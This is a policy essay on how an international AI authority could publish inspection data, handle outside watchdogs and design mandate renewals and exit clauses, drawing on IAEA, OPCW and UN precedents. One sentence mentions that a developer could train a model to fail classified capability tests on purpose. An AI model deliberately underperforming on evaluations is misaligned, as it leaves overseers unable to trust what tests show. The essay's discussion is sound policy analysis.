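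The IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran are confidential, but news agencies usually quote them within hours of the board receiving them. The public learns a lot this way, though whoever leaks a document decides what comes out first. In August 2015 the Associated Press published a draft agreement under which Iranians, rather than IAEA inspectors, would take samples at Parchin, a military site where the IAEA suspected past work on nuclear weapons. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, denied that the agency had handed its inspections over to Iran, but he could not publish the final agreement to show this because it was confidential. Iranians took the samples the next month, under IAEA monitoring. If the IAEA had been free to publish the procedure in advance and explain how it would prevent tampering, Amano could have defended the arrangement much more easily.

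### What an AI authority could publish

Much of what outsiders need to know is about the AI authority itself, while most of the secrets it has to keep are about particular sites, training methods and informants.

| What to publish | When | What outsiders could check | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, counting methods and the reasons for changes | Before a rule takes effect, or within a week in an emergency | Whether everyone gets the same treatment | Details of dangerous training methods |
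| Inspections by country, and refusals by inspectors or governments | Every three months | Whether some countries get an easier time | Names of sites |
| Error rates | Every year | How much a single alarm proves | Which disguises fool which sensors |
| Budget, donors and late payments | Every three months | Who might have leverage | Security arrangements |
| Full inspection reports | After three years | Whether the earlier summaries were honest | Secrets that are still dangerous |

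Published rules have to be precise. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training (the first stage of training) took 90% to 99% of the computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of computing power for later training and for generating artificial data, which regulators often leave out. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP for pre-training, 10²³ for later training and 2 × 10²³ to generate data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁴, so the run exceeds a limit of 10²⁴ only if data generation counts. Unless the authority publishes its counting rule, outsiders can't tell whether an approval followed the rule or was a favour.

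Inspection counts can expose bias without identifying any site. Suppose half of the registered data centres are in the United States and the authority picks 200 sites at random in a year. About 100 should be American. If the published figure were 70, the probability of getting a number that low by chance would be less than one in 10,000, and reporters could ask the authority to explain it. The authority would have to count visits prompted by suspicion separately, since it has good reason to make more of those in some countries than in others. It should also combine the figures for countries that have only one or two sites, because reporting "one refusal in Iceland" might identify the company.

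The authority could measure its error rate by having its oversight office secretly run forbidden training at a few cooperating sites and publish the share that inspectors caught. It should also report its own near misses, such as a sensor switched off for a week. Organisations rarely report near misses unless required to. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university whose chatbot had been opening students' personal records without needing to. The engineers had fixed the fault but kept no official record, and outsiders learned of it only because the university had chosen to hire an auditor.

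A three-year delay would protect most commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in training methods. At that rate, a three-year-old method would need 27 times as much computation as a current one, so few competitors would want it. However, the MIRI draft's ban on research would slow that improvement and keep old secrets valuable for longer. The oversight office could extend the delay for particular passages, as long as it gave a reason and a new date each time.

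### Watchdogs with their own evidence

Some outside groups have caught violations, or cleared a suspect, without any official powers. The 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines has no permanent inspection body. In 1998 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities, set up the Landmine Monitor to report on every country. Human Rights Watch, a member of the campaign, investigated claims that Yemen's Republican Guard had laid thousands of mines near the capital in 2011. The Yemeni government admitted a violation in November 2013, and the Monitor then tracked Yemen's response in its country reports. The Monitor cannot force anyone to answer, but mines leave craters and injured people, so local researchers can find evidence without the army's permission.

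Seismologists have an even better source of evidence, because no government can stop a large underground explosion from shaking the ground in other countries. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University used records from stations outside Russia to locate the tremor under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. A smaller tremor had followed a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. In November the CIA accepted that the August event had not been a nuclear test. The suspicion could have damaged the nuclear test ban treaty, which President Clinton had just sent to the Senate.

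Satellite images are harder to interpret. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites, including what it described as a nuclear fuel plant at Natanz. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, published commercial satellite images of Natanz and concluded that the site was probably for enriching uranium. IAEA inspectors confirmed this when they visited two months later.

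The institute's work on Parchin was more controversial. In August 2015, while Congress was debating the nuclear deal with Iran, it published images of vehicles at the site and suggested that Iran might be cleaning up before inspectors arrived. Iran's foreign minister said the vehicles were there for road works and accused the deal's opponents of spreading lies. In December, the IAEA reported that Iran's extensive work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to find out what had happened there. This supported the institute's general suspicion but did not establish what those vehicles were doing. Critics could reasonably say that the institute had read too much into the images, and its supporters could reasonably reply that Iran had a record of hiding evidence at Parchin.

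In the Russian case, any seismologist with the same records could repeat the analysis. An AI authority could likewise make disputes over satellite images easier to settle by buying the images and giving every qualified group the same set.

### Estimating AI computing from outside

From satellite images, and in the United States often from public permits for backup generators, analysts can estimate how much power an AI data centre can draw and how many chips it could hold. They learn much less about what the chips are doing. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that OpenAI's 400,000-chip system in Abilene, Texas, can perform 10²¹ operations per second. If it achieved 40% of that for 90 days, it could carry out

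0.4 × 10²¹ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

enough for one enormous training run or about thirty runs of 10²⁶. It could also spend the whole time answering users' questions, and the building would look the same.

Power records would help a little, because training keeps chips busy day and night while chatbot traffic falls when users are asleep. But an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work, and utilities seldom publish hourly figures for a single customer. Small sites are easy to miss, and the satellite search overlooked every one below 10 megawatts. Researchers find more sites in countries with public permits and a free press, so a map of known data centres partly reflects how open each country is. A watchdog that counted suspicious sites by country could make the United States look worse than China for this reason alone.

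Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may spread a training run over many sites. Outsiders can estimate how many chips are shipped. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Such estimates are useful for following the industry's growth but far too coarse to detect cheating. A 5% error in the total would be 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

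Outsiders' estimates for individual models are no better. A common method is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learned from, and then by six. A model with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters trained on 3 × 10¹³ tokens would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider who guessed twice the true value for both numbers would get about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the true figure, and would wrongly place the model above a 10²⁶ threshold.

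Developers usually keep their training compute figures secret, but in December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since unmonitored clusters might already be big enough to be dangerous. Another user replied that the largest models could still have used more, because Kaplan's statement covered only "most" models.

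Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figures either. A reputation for efficient training helps its business, but it also had something to lose. Sam McCandlish, another of its founders, said Anthropic now supports a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which might cover more of its own models than its competitors', according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

An authority would know the real numbers for the runs it had approved. It could publish how far outside estimates had missed without naming any model, for example that they were too high for 14 of 20 runs, by a factor of three on average. Analysts could then improve their methods, and reporters would know how much weight to give an estimate that contradicted the authority.

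### The unpublished American framework

The United States began reviewing the most powerful AI models in 2026 and has published very little about how it does this. In June, President Trump ordered officials to draw up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to new models before their release. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones the framework covers, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). The law firm contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria are public.

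Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it widely only after officials agreed. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is therefore "voluntary" in name only. His Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress often criticizes Trump, but anyone able to read the framework could settle Conner's questions.

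In early August, the White House said its AI framework was finished but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 1 September, Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

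In late October the administration refused to release the key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the administration withheld 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework. One exemption it cited protects classified information. Another mainly protects internal advice and drafts, which is an odd reason to withhold finished rules that companies are supposed to follow.

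Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to fail them on purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or ability, so developers know whether they face a review.

Secrecy also harms honest officials. Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican Party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and denying it to the Democrats. Nobody has shown that this happened, but officials who publish neither their criteria nor their list of partners cannot easily disprove it.

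Even so, Protect Democracy had more power than it would have against an international agency. It could sue, and the government then had to list each record it withheld, with a description and the legal grounds. That is how the public knows the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. An AI authority would be immune from such a lawsuit, so the treaty would have to require a similar list and let a judge on the appeals panel order disclosure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes much the same for AI companies. A supervisor would read the full record of each important decision, and the public would get a summary. The company could leave things out only for a stated reason and period, and could never hide that the record existed.

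### Giving outsiders a formal role

Observer seats would let independent groups attend meetings, speak and see which governments blocked a decision. The seats cost little, but governments usually decide who gets them. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited fifteen years for official status at the UN, mostly because India kept asking it more questions. The treaty could instead admit any group that met published conditions, unless two-thirds of the members voted to reject it within 60 days.

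Observers would still have to leave when the council discussed secret evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for closer access, in which outside evaluators would work inside the company and see much the same information as its own risk assessors. An authority could host a few outside experts on similar terms. They could not tell the public what they had read, but they could say whether the authority's published summary was fair. Someone other than the authority would have to choose the experts, since the authority could otherwise pick only people sympathetic to it.

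A right to submit evidence matters more than a seat, because a group that has found a suspicious building needs somebody to visit it. Canada, Mexico and the United States already have such a procedure for environmental law. Residents can complain to a joint commission that a government is not enforcing its own rules, and the commission's staff can ask that government to respond. But the staff need the votes of two of the three governments before they can prepare a full factual record. An AI authority's inspectors should be able to follow up a submission without the council's approval, at least at declared sites.

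The authority should also have to reply to submissions within 30 days. If it received 3,000 a year, each took an hour to screen, and a tenth needed two days' further work, the total would be about 7,800 hours, or full-time work for five people. AI-written complaints could easily multiply that, so only submissions with a location, a date and evidence that staff can check should get an individual answer. The answer might say only that the authority had closed the matter or was still looking into it, and the authority would give its reasons once doing so no longer put an investigation at risk.

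Outside groups also need funders who have no stake in their findings. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models. OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this. Nobody showed that the funding had distorted any results, but it gave critics a reason to doubt them.

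The treaty could put 1% of the authority's budget into a trust for independent monitoring, with directors whom neither the authority nor the council appoints. If the authority had a budget like the OPCW's €83 million, the trust would receive €830,000 a year, enough for a few small teams and some satellite images. Five-year grants would make it harder to punish a critical report, though the trust would still lose income if a large member stopped paying its dues. Groups that took the trust's money would have to refuse money from AI companies.

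### Does publicity help cheats?

Some publicity gives a government time to remove evidence before inspectors arrive. In May 2003 Iranian exiles publicly accused Iran of secret weapons research at Lavizan-Shian in Tehran. By the following spring Iran had demolished the buildings and removed soil from the site. IAEA inspectors took samples there in June 2004 and found no nuclear material. Iran said it had cleared the land to return it to the city, but years later the IAEA concluded that Lavizan-Shian had been one of Iran's undeclared nuclear sites. Moving a few hundred chips would take much less time than demolishing a research centre.

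Independent groups could give the authority their evidence first and publish it two weeks later. Inspectors would have time to visit or set up continuous monitoring, and officials could not suppress the evidence because it would soon be public. The treaty should encourage this delay by promising a faster reply to groups that wait, but it should not require the delay, because a group that thought the authority was protecting somebody would have good reason to publish sooner.

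Publishing the odds of an inspection is much less risky than naming a target. If every data centre has a 10% chance of a surprise visit each month, inspectors will visit during a six-month illegal run with probability

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%,

whether or not the operator knows the odds. Publishing them might even deter some operators. But if the authority also promised not to visit the same site twice in a year, a company could start cheating the day after an inspection and be safe for months. The authority should choose sites afresh every month, including the ones it has just visited.

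Technical weaknesses need more care. A researcher who finds a way to fool a power sensor could tell the authority and wait 90 days before publishing, as security researchers often do with software flaws. If the authority had to replace sensors in hundreds of data centres, it might need a year. It should have to convince the oversight office that it was replacing them, since it might otherwise use the delay to avoid embarrassment.

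The governments best able to cheat would learn little from the authority's publications, because they have intelligence services and, under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would receive everything the Technical Body knows. If the authority kept its inspection counts and error rates secret, it would mostly be withholding them from the public and smaller states.

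## Can states end the mandate or leave?

If published figures showed that the authority favored one country's companies over others, and the governing council refused to act, governments would have two last resorts. They could let the authority expire if the treaty contained a sunset clause, which ends a mandate on a set date unless members renew it. Or a government could withdraw on its own. Either threat gives an agency a reason to behave well, but governments can also use these threats against inspectors who are doing their job.

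### What the law assumes

Most treaties contain their own exit terms. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* supplies default rules for those that don't. China has joined it, and the United States has signed but never ratified it, though governments and courts treat most of its rules as binding even on states that haven't joined. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit terms, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless a state can show that the parties intended to allow it or that the nature of the treaty implies it. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice.

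Article 62 allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke, who studied how an agreement to limit AI might end, suggests that one likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. A state that tried to leave on this ground would probably lose in court. Drafters of AI treaties discuss that danger at length, so the parties could hardly call it unforeseen. A rival's progress also makes a training limit harder to accept without changing what the limit requires. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this rule to leave a treaty on Danube dams, partly because new environmental knowledge had not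 been completely unforeseen. Negotiators who want members to be able to leave when an outsider catches up should include that right in the treaty.

A state can also stop complying without leaving. Under Article 60, if one party's serious breach radically changes every party's position, any other party may suspend the treaty for itself. A secret training run by a great power would probably qualify. The suspending state must announce its reasons and, except in urgent cases, wait at least three months for objections. A government that wanted to resume training could falsely accuse another state of a secret run, so other members would need findings they trusted in order to tell a real breach from a pretext.

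### Two inquiries that Russia ended

In August 2015 the Security Council set up an inquiry, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to find out who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The Council extended its one-year mandate twice, the second time until November 2017. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. On 24 October 2017, Russia vetoed another one-year extension. Two days later, the investigators named the government as responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia then vetoed two more attempts to extend the inquiry, including a Japanese proposal for thirty days. Russia complained, correctly, that the investigators had not visited the town, but that was a reason to send them there.

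The attack on Douma came less than five months later, when no international body had a mandate to say who was responsible. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to give that task to its secretariat. Russia has no veto at the OPCW, and the decision had no expiry date.

The Security Council had also employed a panel of experts since 2009 to report on how well countries were enforcing its sanctions against North Korea. The panel needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024, while the experts were investigating reported North Korean arms shipments to Russia, Russia vetoed the renewal. It wanted the Council to put an expiry date on the sanctions as well. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions remained in force because they needed no renewal.

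That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. It published its first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, in May 2025. The team can draw on its members' intelligence, but its members are the United States and ten American allies or close partners. Russia and China can therefore dismiss its reports more easily than those of a panel that included their own nationals.

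| Vote in the Security Council | For | Against | Abstained | Result if ten votes had been enough and nobody had a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria inquiry, 24 October 2017 | 11 | 2 | 2 | Renewed |
| Syria inquiry, 16 November 2017 | 11 | 2 | 2 | Renewed |
| Syria inquiry for thirty days, 17 November 2017 | 12 | 2 | 1 | Renewed |
| North Korea panel, 28 March 2024 | 13 | 1 | 1 | Renewed |

In both cases a country with a stake in the findings could end the work by voting no once. Frequent renewals increase this danger. Suppose that a member with a veto blocks one renewal in ten. An authority that needed a new mandate every year would have to survive 19 votes to last for 20 years, and its chance of doing so would be

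0.9¹⁹ ≈ 14%.

If the mandate came up for renewal every five years, it would have to survive only three votes, and its chance of surviving all three would be 73%. Governments would probably fight harder over a five-year mandate, so the real difference from more frequent renewals may be smaller.

When the Security Council endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, it reversed the default so that a veto could not protect a violator. The old sanctions would return thirty days after a formal complaint unless members voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China called the step invalid, so although the reversed default settled what the Council's rules required, it did not ensure that every state obeyed them.

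### North Korea's two notices

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must describe those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but nobody has the power to reject its explanation.

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites in North Korea after its samples suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea gave notice the next month that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice after talks with the United States, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Under a deal in 1994, North Korea froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power stations. The inspectors still did not get into the two sites. The deal collapsed in late 2002 and North Korea expelled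 the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the following day, because only one day of the old notice period remained.

Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a withdrawal notice before it takes effect, but does not provide for pausing one. On that reading, North Korea owed the other members another three months' notice. Finke notes that many governments do not recognise the withdrawal. This made little practical difference, because North Korea kept its plutonium and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Under Article 70, a state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member, but by then no inspectors were in North Korea to document them. An AI treaty should at least specify that a state that suspends its notice must restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

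Leaving has sometimes improved an agency. The United States quit UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, at the end of 1984, complaining of political bias and bad management, and UNESCO lost a quarter of its budget. It replaced its head in 1987 and cut its staff. Britain, which had also left, returned in 1997 and the United States in 2003. But UNESCO doesn't inspect weapons, so the United States was not leaving to escape inspection. North Korea left over a demand that the IAEA had good reason to make, and the agency could have satisfied North Korea only by dropping that demand.

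### Iran stays in and keeps inspectors out

Iran has kept inspectors away from its most important nuclear sites without leaving the treaty. A July 2025 law suspended cooperation with the IAEA, citing security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the American and Israeli strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). But in November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors had returned and visited many of the facilities that the strikes had not hit.

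A second war began in February 2026. In June, a week after the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By November, few inspections had taken place. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only ones in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Besides losing track of Iran's enriched uranium, the agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant in Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the strikes began.

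Iran blames the attacks for the disruption of inspections. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect. Iran also told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, but that it would resume full inspections when conditions allowed. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. A government whose declared sites have been bombed understandably fears that inspections will provide targets. It would also make the same argument if it were hiding uranium for a weapon, and without access the inspectors cannot tell whether it is.

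Iranian politicians have been threatening to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September lawmakers submitted a bill to leave it, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The deputy speaker said parliament would consider the bill, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). In mid-November a senior member of parliament was still calling withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

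Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, told reporters that senior officials had decided against leaving, and that even debating it could seriously harm the country. According to the Egyptian news site Vetogate, Ardestani thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. This is one politician's view, but his reasoning is sound, because a state gains most from leaving after it has finished whatever the inspectors were there to prevent.

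The threat has not made the IAEA back down. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The board had also referred Iran in September, for the first time in 20 years, but inspectors still have not got into the bombed sites. Iran's example matters for the design of an exit clause because a state can remain a member in name and keep inspectors out if it finds the consequences of leaving too severe. Russia did much the same in 2023, when it suspended its participation in New START, its nuclear treaty with the United States.

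### Two exit clauses for AI

Article XV of the MIRI draft makes the agreement permanent. A state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give the Technical Body twelve months' notice. During that year it must place all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under control approved by the council, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other countries could still use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

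Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, and a state that leaves doesn't have to dismantle its chemical industry. Scher and colleagues fear that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others would follow. They also suggest stronger barriers that negotiators could add. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's clusters that can shut the clusters down permanently, or every new chip could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Countries could also put important data centres abroad, where the host could seize them if the owner withdrew.

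Finke instead proposes a temporary agreement lasting five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits on AI. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
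| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Notice | Twelve months | Four months |
| What a leaver gives up | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and advanced chipmaking equipment | Nothing specified |
| Main fear | One departure restarts the race | An outsider overtakes members who cannot leave in time |

Finke bases the four-month notice period on the time it takes to build a data centre. Suppose a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months, but one frontier data centre took only about four. If a member gives four months' notice on the day construction begins, it will be free to exceed the limit at about the time the outsider is ready to train. If the notice period were 12 months, the member could lose eight months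 to the outsider, which is more than the seven-month lead that Finke estimates American models have over Chinese ones.

Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, falling at the 28th percentile. Finke notes that builders may get faster, which would call for a shorter period. If members could track outsiders' chips well enough to predict a new data centre, they would have more warning and could accept a longer one. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the exit clause.

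The weakness of Finke's terms is that members keep their chips. A country with a million H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit, in

10²⁷ ÷ (10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or 29 days after its notice expired. Its rivals would know this when they received the notice and would have four months to prepare. Some might give notice the same week.

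A fixed end date carries a similar risk. Finke warns that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing for its end, and that companies would know when to lobby. The naval treaty that limited battleships after the First World War had this problem. Japan gave two years' notice of termination in December 1934, the year its navy began designing the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever completed. It started building the ship in 1937, after the treaty expired.

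### Who could afford to leave?

Suppose the United States and China amend the MIRI agreement to give their own companies priority for new AI chips, and South Korea objects. The amendment takes effect as soon as the two agree, so South Korea has to obey it for at least a year even if it gives notice of withdrawal at once. If it has 50,000 H100s in large clusters, it must also give up chips worth about $1.6 billion. Its chipmaking equipment would be a much greater loss. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and semiconductors account for at least a fifth of South Korea's exports, so a government that dismantled those factories over an amendment would soon lose office.

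The threat of withdrawal would therefore give South Korea almost no influence. The two great powers could leave much more easily. The draft does not take away a departing council member's vote during the notice period, so the United States could block any plan to move its own chips. The alternative is to destroy the chips, and nobody could safely force a nuclear power to do that. Although the treaty has unlimited duration, either power could end the agency without withdrawing by refusing to approve the budget, which needs both their votes.

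Scher and colleagues could reply that if South Korea could leave and lose little, so could every other state. If states lost nothing by leaving, a government close to a breakthrough could file a token complaint, wait out its notice and resume training with all its hardware, which would be more dangerous than an unfair amendment. This reply is convincing for computing clusters, which a departing state could use the next day. It is less convincing for memory factories, which cannot train a model, and it does not justify binding states that cannot leave to rules they have no vote on.

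The IAEA's statute treats members that reject an amendment more fairly, because it allows them to leave the organisation. An AI treaty could let such a member either stay under the old rule or leave within six months. A member that left could keep its chips and factories, provided that inspectors could still verify that the chips were not being used for prohibited training. Letting members stay under the old rule would probably cause less damage, but if many states chose to do so, the agreement would impose different rules on different members.

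### Between permanent and temporary

Renewal by a two-thirds majority, with no vetoes, would have saved both the Syria inquiry and the North Korea panel. For an AI authority, the rule would have to account for the United States and China, because the agreement is worth little without them. If one of them were outvoted, it might withdraw and take its chips out of the agreement. But it would then have to give notice, state its reasons and accept the terms of exit, which is harder than casting a veto. The treaty should also keep inspectors at work for a year after any failed renewal, to avoid a gap like the one in which the Douma attack took place.

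Negotiators could set expiry dates for individual powers instead of for the whole authority. The United States tried this with section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act, which covered obtaining business records. Congress extended the power several times with few changes before Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. At the next deadline, in 2015, Congress renewed the power but banned the bulk collection. The expiry dates forced legislators to vote, but they used the votes to restrain the government only after Snowden's disclosure. An AI authority would therefore need to publish how it had used each power before members voted on renewing it.

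The chip register and inspections of declared sites should not expire, because inspectors who lose track of hardware for a year may never find it again. The power to issue emergency thresholds could lapse every three years with little danger, since existing limits would stay in force. It is harder to decide whether research bans should expire. Officials are likely to extend them too far, which is a good reason for an expiry date, but if a ban lapses and researchers publish a cheaper way to train powerful models, no later vote can undo the publication. Members could vote on each ban separately and keep a rejected ban in force for six more months, so that the authority has time to submit a narrower version.

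A hearing could distinguish a complaint about the authority from a wish to break the limits. The MIRI draft does not require a departing state to give its reasons. A treaty could require the state to send them to every party, and an independent panel could question both the state and the authority and report within sixty days. The panel could not stop the state from leaving, but its finding would decide the terms of departure. If the panel found that the authority had abused its powers, the state could keep its hardware under remote monitoring. If it found that the complaint was a pretext, the state would have to give up its clusters before the notice period ended.

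North Korea would have lost such a hearing in 1993. Iran's case in 2025 would have been much harder. A panel might have accepted the danger of further strikes as a reason to delay visits to the bombed sites, but still required Iran to account for its uranium through a channel the attackers could not read. The panel would also have to word its findings carefully, because a ruling that a state was leaving on a pretext might encourage another government to attack it during the notice period. The treaty could reduce that risk by prohibiting force against a departing state as long as it let inspectors watch its chips.
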